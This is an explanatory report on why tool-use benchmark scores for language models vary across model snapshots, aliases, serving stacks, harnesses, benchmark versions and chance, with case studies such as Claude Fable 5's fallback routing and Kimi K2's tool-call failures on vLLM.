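# Reliability of tool-use benchmark scores across model versions, API snapshots and test dates

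## What a tool-use score is and what can change it

A tool-use benchmark tests how well a language model operates software. The model receives a request in ordinary language and descriptions of functions it may run, such as searching flights, cancelling an order or reading a file. It replies with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. A program runs the function and returns the result, the model continues, and at the end a grader decides whether the task succeeded. The score is usually the share of tasks that succeeded. Leaderboards rank models by this score, and people use the rankings to choose models and to judge how fast the field is progressing.

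A tool-use score may change when the same model is tested again. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 everyday tasks, 23 times with the same model and setup. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The runs give no evidence that the provider had made the model worse, but someone who had seen only the highest score on a leaderboard and the lowest from a rerun a month later would probably have concluded that it had. Because the score also depends on other factors, nobody can tell whether the model changed without knowing whether those factors changed too.

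### One task from start to finish

τ-bench, a customer-service test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced, makes a convenient example. In one of its airline tasks a customer holds a basic economy ticket and wants to change the flight. The airline's written policy does not allow that. The model should refuse the change and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

The *harness* is the program that gives the model its tasks, runs its tool calls and records the outcome. It starts by sending the policy, descriptions of 13 tools and the customer's first message to an *endpoint*, the network address and model name through which one provider serves a model. A second language model plays the customer. It follows instructions that the tested model cannot see and writes its messages anew on every run.

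The *serving stack* is the software and hardware behind the endpoint that turn a request into model input, run the model and turn its output into a reply. A language model only continues text, so the stack first has to combine the messages and tool descriptions into one long text, following a set of rules called the *chat template*. To look up the booking, the model continues that text with the name of the lookup function and the reservation number, in whatever notation it learned in training. Then the *tool-call parser*, a piece of code, has to recognize that passage as a tool call and extract it in structured form.

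Much can go wrong at this point that the model did not cause. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026, *CAREFUL-Bench*) read the grading code of BFCL, another well-known benchmark, and found that it applies a separate decoder for each model and silently drops any step that fails to decode. A sensible call in an unexpected notation is therefore treated as if the model had made no call. Liu and Han (2026, *Asking Earns Nothing*) cite an extreme case in which a researcher named Wang raised one model's BFCL score from 0.00 to 0.96 by changing only the serving adapter, the code that connects the model to the test.

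If the parser extracts the call correctly, the harness runs it. τ-bench's tools are Python functions that read and write a mock database, so the same call on the same data always gives the same result. The model receives the fare class, explains the policy and waits for an answer. If the customer agrees, the model makes further calls to cancel and rebook. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal.

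The grader then makes two checks. It compares the final database with a goal state that the benchmark's designers worked out in advance, and it searches the model's messages for any information the customer needed. Each check gives 0 or 1 and the result is their product, so failing either check fails the task. In a retail task from the same benchmark, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, will settle for whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. The model passes if the only change to the database is the return of that bottle to the right credit card, and if its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Its phrasing and any extra lookups don't affect the result. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the model would also pass if it issued the return without asking for confirmation, even though the store's policy requires it to ask.

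### How four benchmark families grade

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), describes a benchmark that began with a simpler method. It grades single requests by comparing abstract syntax trees, which means breaking the model's call down into a function name and arguments and matching these against a reference, without running the call. The multi-turn part does run the calls. It has 800 conversations set in eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking site. After each turn, the grader checks that the services are in the state the reference calls would have left them in, and that the model's results include every result those calls returned. The user's messages are scripted, so a model that stops to ask a question gets no answer, and if the reference has a call on that turn, the model fails the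 whole conversation.

BFCL's overall score is a *composite score*, a weighted average of several test results. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the guide to a separate tool for running the benchmark, gives weights of 40% for "agentic" tasks (web search and memory), 30% for multi-turn conversations, and 10% each for two sets of single-turn calls and for hallucination, which tests whether the model refrains from calling a function when none fits. In a sample run in the guide, with ten questions per category, the model qwen-plus scored 52% overall, with 95% on hallucination, 85% on each single-turn set, 37.5% on multi-turn conversations and 36% on agentic tasks. According to the instructions for BFCL's own harness, summary scores count every category the tester skipped as zero. Under that rule, the same answers would score about 38% overall if the tester skipped the agentic tasks.

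*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps τ-bench's simulated customer and adds a telephone-support domain in which the customer also has tools. The customer can switch airplane mode on or off on a mock phone while the model works on the phone company's records. Each task has its own success criteria, which can include τ-bench's database comparison, tests on the final state (such as whether the phone has service), required information in the replies, and a list of actions that must appear in the conversation. In the telephone domain, only the tests on the final state count.

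LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for finding and calling external tools. The programs that offer the tools are called MCP servers. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen et al., 2025) includes 70 servers with 527 tools, and the model must find the tools it needs. Many of the tasks depend on news, prices or weather, so a fixed answer key would soon be out of date. Instead, a language model checks the record of each run against a list of key points and marks the run a success or a failure.

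Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, wrote 1,000 tasks for 36 servers and had the judge grade only the final answer. Each task has about five factual claims on average, and the judge scores each claim 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it half meets it and 0 if it does not. The task passes if the mean score is at least 0.75. On a task with four claims, an answer that meets three passes, while one that meets two and half meets a third fails with a mean of 0.625.

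These designs introduce variation at different points. BFCL's grader always gives the same saved conversation the same result. τ-bench's database check is equally consistent, but the simulated customer's replies vary, so two runs of a task produce different conversations. With a language-model judge, the grading can vary as well. Bandi and colleagues had three judges grade every task, and a model's score shifted by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the judge.

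### Five things that can move a score

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, groups the reasons scores differ into benchmark setup (prompt, surrounding software, environment, scoring) and model access (API, provider, deployment). To tell whether a model changed, it is more useful to divide the causes further into five: the model, how it is served, the harness, the benchmark version and chance.

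Strictly speaking, the model is its weights, the numbers that training produced, but customers of a commercial service see only a name. A *snapshot* is a model version offered under a dated name, which the provider says it will not replace. An *alias* is an undated name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company pointed its alias `chat-latest` to a new model on October 7, 2026 and again on November 24. Google changes the model behind its "latest" aliases with every release. Readers therefore can't tell which model earned a score reported under an alias unless the tester also recorded where the alias pointed. *TwinCheck* (2026), a study that used BFCL's multi-turn tasks, gives the alias (`gpt-5.6`), the model behind it (GPT-5.6 Sol) and the month of the test.

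Some undated names, however, are snapshots rather than aliases. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, undated names such as `claude-opus-4-6` have each referred to one fixed version since the Claude 4.6 generation, while the older `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

A model's behavior can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic tells customers that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its name and weights stay the same, and that this occasionally produces minor differences. A model's *configuration* is everything behind an endpoint that can affect its answers, including weights, serving stack, filters and routing. Some configuration changes have larger effects. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and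 GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how both models received images, kept the names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. The fix may have changed scores on tests in which the model works from screenshots, but it should not have affected text-only tests of tool calls. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, many companies serve the same weights in different configurations, and Epoch AI names the choice of provider as the biggest source of variance in evaluation results.

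The harness can affect the score through its prompts, step limits, error handling and the way it presents tools. EvalScope, for example, has a setting for whether the model uses its native function-calling interface or gets its instructions through the prompt. When Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act directly and not ask questions, its score in the BFCL category where the user leaves out a needed value rose from 31.5% to 45.0% on the same test items.

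Tests run under the same benchmark name can also differ. EvalScope's guide to BFCL V4 installs a version of the test package from October 2025, while Kovalenko and Redchych examined one from March 2026. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, an adaptation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, covers only a simplified part of the benchmark. Maintainers also sometimes correct errors in the answer keys, which changes scores even if the models stay the same.

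Scores can also change by chance, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, including the models that play customers and judges. *Rerun noise* is the variation in a score when the same test is repeated with nothing deliberately changed. The 19-point spread on LiveMCPBench combines noise from the tested model and from the marking. Some benchmarks also publish *pass^k*, the probability that a model succeeds on a task in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks, which is not comparable to an ordinary success rate.

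### Three comparisons that readers confuse

When two scores for "the same model" disagree, they may come from any of three kinds of comparison, each of which lets different factors vary.

| Comparison | Model | Serving | Harness | Benchmark version | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot on two dates | Same, on the provider's word | May differ | Same if the tester kept it | Same if the tester kept it | Differs |
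| Two snapshots of one product line | Differs | May differ | Sometimes has to differ | Same if the tester kept it | Differs |
| One model on two leaderboards | Same only if both tested the same snapshot | May differ | Usually differs | May be another test altogether | Differs |

To find out whether a hosted service has drifted, a tester can run the same snapshot on two dates. If the tester kept the harness and benchmark fixed, and the provider kept its promise about the weights, only serving changes or chance can explain a different score. A drop well beyond rerun noise then points to serving. But if the tester also updated the test package between runs, which takes one install command, the tester can't tell whether the provider caused the drop.

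A comparison between two snapshots of one product line should change only the model, but keeping everything else the same is difficult. EvalScope's sample configuration for BFCL sets the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's word choice, to 0. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and it makes tool calls only through OpenAI's newer Responses API. Anyone who tested an older OpenAI model with that temperature setting, or through the older Chat Completions API, has to alter the harness to test the new one, so the difference between the two scores reflects both the new model and the altered harness. The harness can have a large effect. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own API and the standard Chat Completions format.

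The largest score gaps can appear when the same model is on two leaderboards, and these gaps may be the least meaningful. In Liu and Han's runs, GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% on BFCL's multi-turn conversations. On MCP-Atlas, it was in a group that scored between 67% and 77%. Both scores can be correct even if the model didn't change, because the benchmarks have different requirements. BFCL requires every turn to match a reference while the user ignores all questions, and MCP-Atlas requires a final answer that covers three quarters of the claims.

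Scores reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable, because the grading can differ. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that chooses a model for each request, includes results on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, but it grades each turn separately and starts each one from the correct state. An early mistake therefore fails only one turn, whereas under BFCL's official rule it fails the whole conversation. The same model would tend to score lower on the same questions under the official rule.

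## Identifying the model behind a published score

To reproduce a published score or compare it with another, a tester first has to work out which model produced it. A leaderboard entry such as "GPT-5.5" identifies a product but doesn't specify which snapshot the original tester called, how much reasoning the model did before answering, which company served it, or whether a second model wrote some of the replies.

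### What a model name fixes

Providers make different promises about whether a snapshot will change. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offers the alias `gpt-5.5` and the snapshot `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, and tells customers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model" and keep its behavior consistent. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID while that ID exists, and gives any updated version a new ID. Google makes a weaker commitment, saying that stable models "usually don't change."

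These promises cover the model better than the service around it. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing the software that runs it. OpenAI stated that the weights were unchanged, and the model kept its name. Anthropic considers this kind of change to the serving software the most likely cause when a previously stable ID behaves unexpectedly. A snapshot name in a published result is therefore good evidence about the weights, if one trusts the provider, but weak evidence about the rest of the configuration.

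Aliases are harder to trace, and some look like snapshots. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on March 3, 2026 and pointed it to a newer model on March 16 without changing the version number in the name. OpenAI's changelog also calls the alias `chat-latest` a "snapshot".

One model name also covers several reasoning settings. Many current models let the caller choose how much they reason before answering. If the harness leaves the setting out, the provider's default applies, which is medium effort for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, prints the effort level beside each name, as in "Claude Opus 5 (max)" and "Grok 4.6 (high)". OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends replacing `gpt-5-pro-2025-10-06` with `gpt-5.6-sol`, with the reasoning mode set to "pro". Because "pro" was part of the old model's name but is now only a setting in the request, readers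 need such labels more than they used to.

The provider and region also matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 is `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on Anthropic's own API and `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001` on Google Cloud. When Amazon serves newer Claude models across several regions, their IDs begin with a prefix such as `us.` or `global.`. A report that shortens the ID to "Claude Fable 5.2" omits this prefix. Amazon has also offered OpenAI models since June 2026, with features that vary by region. Testers should publish the exact ID they sent, along with the provider, reasoning setting and date.

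### How long a snapshot stays available

Even a complete record helps only while the snapshot exists. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialized variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal compliance. Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*.

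In practice, testers have a little over a year to use a snapshot before the company retires it. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire its Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, dated September 29, 2025, and withdrew it two months later. OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07` is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Requests to a retired model fail, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test to check an old score.

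A retired model can sometimes still be tested. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who need a model after its shutdown date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, so a snapshot may remain available there after Anthropic retires it from its own API, though scores from another platform involve a different serving stack. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to offer past models again at some point.

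API providers can also remove request settings, as Anthropic did with temperature in the API version dated October 21, 2026. Earlier API versions already reject any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. A tester who wants to repeat a temperature-0 run on an older Claude model therefore needs an older API version as well as the right model ID. Anyone who plans to track progress over several years should run each new snapshot alongside the old one while both still work, and keep the full transcripts.

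### Changed behavior and lost capability

A newer snapshot can score worse than the one it replaces without being less capable. The best-known dispute about this concerns *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these figures as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

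The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to both results. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored 0%. They found that the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "not prime", usually without checking for divisors. In the programming test, the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. These marks display as a code block in a chat window but cause an error when run as code. Chen and colleagues had not removed them, so correct code could fail.

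Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to the test. The drop in accuracy was smaller but still large, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve on an even mix of primes and composites. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to think step by step. This was still a change in how the model responded to a prompt, and a different prompt might have brought the reasoning back.

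Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between a model's *capability*, what it can do with a suitable prompt, and its *behavior*, what it does with a particular one. Tool-use scores measure behavior inside one harness, so a score may drop only because the parser cannot read the new snapshot's tool calls. A tester can check for this by reading the failed transcripts, correcting the parser and grading the same replies again. If the score recovers, the model still had the capability. If it doesn't, a few reasonable changes to the prompt are worth trying before concluding that the model lost the capability. The change in behavior is a real problem either way for a company whose software depends on the old prompt and parser.

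The 2023 result is also weaker evidence of hidden change than is commonly thought, because Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different names, `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`. Only people who used the undated `gpt-4` saw behavior change under the same name. The comparison can no longer be repeated directly on OpenAI's standard API, because the company shut down the March snapshot on March 26, 2026 and scheduled the June one to shut down on October 23.

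### Many configurations behind one dated name

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined whether anything changes behind a single dated model name. They used `system_fingerprint`, a short string that OpenAI returned with each reply. OpenAI described it as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed.

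Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names, in 116 rounds of 100 requests per name. Every request used the same prompt, temperature (0) and seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable), and came from one US account at a stable internet address. They deliberately varied only the time, so any variation in the fingerprints had to come from OpenAI's side.

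| Model name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of replies with the commonest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4.1` | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4o` | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the most consistent snapshot returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in fewer than one in five replies. No single fingerprint identified the snapshot behind the alias `gpt-4o`, but a tester who had logged the fingerprints could have worked it out. The alias shared 121 fingerprints with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which OpenAI documented as its target, while the May and November snapshots shared none with any other model name.

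The study is strong evidence that a dated name does not lead to one fixed configuration. It doesn't show that scores changed, because Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints and did not grade any answers. OpenAI has not publicly documented exactly what the fingerprints encode. Two fingerprints might stand for different numerical precision, which can alter a model's output, or for two groups of machines that run the same software in the same way. Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable when it leads to configurations that differ *materially*, and a count of fingerprints can't establish that.

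Even if some configurations performed better than others, a benchmark run with hundreds of requests would probably reach many of them, and a second run would reach a similar mixture. The average score would change only if the mixture changed, for example because OpenAI moved most of the traffic to new software. To detect that, a tester has to measure the model's output over time, for instance by tracking the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

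Fingerprints are of little use for new tests because OpenAI has deprecated the field and left it out of the Responses API, the only interface through which GPT-6 Astra makes tool calls. Ristea and Mavroudis propose a stronger replacement, in which the provider runs the model inside secure hardware that signs each reply together with proof of the weights and software that produced it. A tester could then confirm the configuration without seeing the weights. The scheme needs the provider's cooperation, and AI services do not yet have the infrastructure to manage the signing keys.

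### Claude Fable 5: one name, two models

A different model sometimes answered requests sent to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic placed classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse, around Fable 5 to cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's output to copy its abilities). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also gave selected organizations the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

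In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 took over flagged requests automatically. On the API, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request produces a refusal unless the caller has turned on *fallback*, which retries it on another model. The API returns the refusal as a normal response, often with no content, rather than as an error. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *Fallbacks*, a guide to its testing framework Inspect, that a refused task typically scores zero and then looks the same as a genuine failure. Inspect stops with an error after a refusal only if the tester has turned that option on.

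Testers could thus publish very different scores for Fable 5 without making a mistake. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, includes two sets of results from the testing company Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with a score of 93.18% with fallback, but 94th with 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Across the company's whole index, the scores barely differed (75.14% against 74.92%) because few of the other questions triggered the classifiers.

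Other testers separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took over. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rates were 22.8% and 17.6% respectively. The classifiers chose which tasks to divert, and those tasks may have been harder, so the gap does not measure the difference between the two models. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

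Fallback probably has little effect on most tool-use benchmarks, because tasks such as changing a customer's flight are unlikely to trigger a cybersecurity classifier. Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index, a composite score from ten tests, with fallback on. It recorded fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, but in only 2% of tasks on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work.

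Anthropic's current API has a refusal category that could affect tool-use tests in particular. It covers requests that ask a model to reproduce its private reasoning. A harness can trigger it by accident through the wording of a tool description, or through a tool argument called "reasoning" that the model has to fill in. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so under the default settings the refusal stands and the task may score zero.

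The other is *sticky routing*: after a conversation falls back, the API sends its later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One flagged message early in a long task can therefore result in Opus 4.8 making most of the tool calls. Because the API identifies a conversation by a hash of its earlier content, a repeat of the same task within the hour might also go to the fallback model. Repeated attempts at a task would then not be independent.

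This kind of substitution can be traced because each API response names the model that produced it and a usage log lists every attempt. Inspect saves this information for each reply and totals the fallbacks for each task. But it applies the fallback setting only on Anthropic's own API, and ignores it with a warning on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. The same test command can therefore give a score that mixes results from different models on one provider, and a score that includes many refusals on another. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs for it.

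The second model can also change. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 in September, it used Anthropic's default fallback, which could choose either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5. Anthropic decides which model handles each category of request and can revise that choice, so default fallback works much like an alias. A tester who wants a repeatable result should name the fallback model. In the same announcement, Artificial Analysis listed the original Fable 5 at 62 on its index, down from 64.9 in June. A reader can't tell from the name and the two scores whether the model, the routing or the tests in the index had changed.

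Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has complained about leaderboards that rank services of this kind beside single models. An open-weight model in the same table has to do every task itself. The counterargument is that leaderboards compare the services customers can use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* supports this with the good point that a score taken without the classifiers would describe a version of Fable 5 that the public cannot reach. The whole service's score is therefore the right one for choosing a product, but the wrong one for claims about what the underlying model can do. Here it probably understates the model's ability, because the fallback model was weaker. Artificial Analysis sensibly named the fallback model beside the score and published the share of tasks it handled.

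## Checking how the model is served

After identifying the model, a tester should check how it is served. The effect of serving is clearest in open-weight models. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran such models on several inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate its text, with the same prompts, hardware and sampling settings. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school math problems with the reference engine and 61.9% with Ollama. Two of Ollama's defaults caused much of the gap. It added an extra marker to the start of each prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalized the model for repeating words, and turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

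Those problems involved no tools. Tool calls give the serving stack more chances to go wrong.

### Where a tool call can fail

Each part of the serving stack tends to leave its own traces when it fails.

| Part | Typical sign in the results | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Fluent replies but few tool calls | Compare the finished prompt with one built from the developer's template |
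| Tool-call parser | Call notation in ordinary text, or arguments of the wrong type | Read the raw text the model wrote |
| Constrained decoding | Well-formed calls with wrong content, or endless repeated calls | Rerun with the constraint off |
| Output limit | Replies that stop midway | Check why each reply ended, then raise the limit |
| Timeouts and rate limits | Errors or empty replies, often on the longest tasks | Count failed requests separately |
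| Numerical precision | Small differences in both directions, with no errors | Compare many tasks with a copy run at known precision |

A template fault damages the text that the model reads, while a parser fault loses or alters a call that the model wrote correctly. NVIDIA separated parser faults from the model's own mistakes by inspecting failed replies from Dynamo, its serving software. In NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 test requests. NVIDIA attributed 21 of these failures to Dynamo. Three were timeouts, and the other 18 included cases where a tool call ended up in the model's reasoning text. With a newer version of Dynamo, only two requests failed, both because the model asked for clarification when it should have started work. The newer version did not help GPT-OSS 120B, which failed 14 of 48 requests on both versions.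 NVIDIA attributed only two of those failures to Dynamo.

A broken parser can even raise part of a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested four models on BFCL questions, but the parser could not read one model's notation. That model got 10.5% of its calls right but scored 97.5% on questions where no function fits, because the grader counted every unreadable call as a decision not to call. Verma left the model out of the comparison. If a model does very well on BFCL's hallucination category and very badly on everything else, the parser is the first thing to check.

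Some servers prevent malformed calls with *constrained decoding*. Models write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the server blocks any token that would break the required format. For tool calls, the format comes from the tool's *schema*, a formal description of its arguments. The call then has the right form, but it may still name the wrong function or contain the wrong values. In Verma's tests, constrained decoding raised the share of well-formed calls from Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote well-formed calls, and their accuracy did not change.

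Constrained decoding can also lower scores. On math problems, Verma compared asking a model for an answer in JSON, a common data format, with forcing it to write JSON. Forcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3 points. A provider that turns on constrained decoding may therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

Output limits can have even larger effects. Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on the math problems when Verma stopped each reply after eight tokens, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Nobody would choose an eight-token limit for a benchmark, but reasoning models can reach much higher limits before they make a call or give an answer. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning and set the limit to 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning and accuracy was 8.4%. Timeouts have a similar effect, because they cut off the replies that take longest.

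The last cause is numerical precision. Many providers use *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and run faster. Even at the same precision, engines may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which may change the rest of the reply. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) found significant score differences between two engines that ran the same model in the same 16-bit format. When Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimizations, scores on a set of 198 science questions moved by up to 3.5 points in either direction, and no single optimization consistently helped or hurt.

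### How Kimi K2 lost its tool calls on vLLM

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer sent about 4,000 requests to a copy of the model running on vLLM, a widely used inference engine, and compared the results with those from Moonshot's official service.

| | Official service | vLLM before repair | vLLM after repair |
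|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a tool call | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |

The engineer found three faults, the first of them in the prompt. A chat template normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, but Kimi's added the marker only when it received a setting called `add_generation_prompt`. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that Kimi's code declared by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all argument, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the conversation in plain text. To locate the fault, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent it to a simpler endpoint that applies no template, and most of the failures disappeared. Moonshot then declared the setting by name.

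The second fault appeared in longer conversations. When the model had called a tool earlier without writing any text, the history contained an empty message. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, but Kimi's template was written for plain text, so it printed the list's programming notation, including the brackets, into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

The third problem was in vLLM's parser. Kimi gives each tool call an ID such as `functions.search:2`. If the history contained IDs in another style, the model sometimes copied that style and wrote `search:2`. The parser found the function name by splitting the ID at the dot, so it failed when there was no dot, and vLLM discarded a call that was otherwise fine. The official service avoids this by renaming old IDs before the model reads them, and Moonshot recommends that other providers do the same.

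These repairs raised the number of valid calls more than fourfold. vLLM's results table gives 1,007 valid and 318 invalid calls, but its text gives 971 and 316, with no explanation for the difference. Moonshot's published results also give 1,007 for vLLM, so that is probably the better figure to cite.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. The model itself makes this mistake, but Moonshot's service prevents it with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent. The official service made no invalid calls partly because of the Enforcer, so someone who downloads the weights and fixes every template fault should still expect a lower score.

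### Moonshot's vendor verifier

The test requests came from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which the company built after users reported that Kimi K2's tool calls worked better with some providers than with others. The verifier uses two measures to compare each provider's replies with the official service's replies to the same requests.

*Trigger F1* measures whether the provider's copy calls tools on the same requests as the official service. It combines precision, the share of the provider's calls that the official service also made, with recall, the share of the official service's calls that the provider also made. The formula simplifies to:

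trigger F1 = 2 × requests on which both called a tool ÷ (provider's calls + official service's calls)

In the results that Moonshot published in November 2025, the repaired vLLM called a tool on 1,325 requests and the official service on 1,274. The published precision implies that both called a tool on about 1,086 of the same requests, so trigger F1 is 2 × 1,086 ÷ 2,599, or 83.6%. The official service's own results also vary between runs. When Moonshot reran it several times, trigger F1 averaged 84% with a low of 82.7%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. By this measure, the repaired vLLM decided when to call a tool about as well as the official service.

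*Schema accuracy* is the share of a provider's tool calls that match the schema. For the repaired vLLM, it was 76% (1,007 out of 1,325). This measure can be misleading on its own. Before the repair, vLLM's schema accuracy was 88% (218 out of 248), even though it was missing most of its calls. Groq had perfect schema accuracy but a trigger F1 of only 69.5%. Five other services had schema accuracy between 72% and 73.2%, close to the repaired vLLM's. They may have lacked an Enforcer too, although Moonshot's table does not give causes.

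Neither measure shows whether a call was correct. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* describes a run in which a small Llama model tried to change a booking with an invented reservation number and a passenger named John Doe. The call matched the schema. The verifier also scores providers against Moonshot's own service, so a provider whose copy of the model made better decisions about when to call a tool would get a lower trigger F1. The verifier is a good test for deployment faults but a poor way to rank providers that pass.

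Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a newer version alongside Kimi K2.6. The new version keeps the tool-call test and adds checks of request settings, image input, long answers and coding. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot had found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the strange scores users reported, and its API now enforces the correct settings when the model reasons before answering. For a smaller check, EvalScope includes the original tool-call test for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the model, with an acceptance threshold of 73%.

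### Refused requests recorded as 0%

Some requests fail before the model reads them. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to four programs that run open-weight models, mostly with default settings.

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | Call as plain text | Call as plain text | Refused | Call as plain text |
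| Llama-3.2 3B | Structured call | Structured call | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phi-3-mini | Refused | Text reply | Refused | Text reply |
| Gemma-3 270M | Refused | Text reply | Not tested | Not tested |

Ollama rejected some models because their templates did not declare support for tools. vLLM rejected every tool request until the tester turned on tool calling and chose a parser. Even then, it recognized no tool calls from the two models Tang and Zheng tried.

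After several retries, the harness saved a general error message as though the model had written it, which made the refusals look like failures by the model. Counting tool calls in the transcripts would have given Phi-3 and Gemma-3 a score of 0%, although neither had received a request. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, Phi-3 made valid calls in 38% of its turns on average, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 did so in every turn in which it replied. A harness should therefore record a refused request as a separate outcome.

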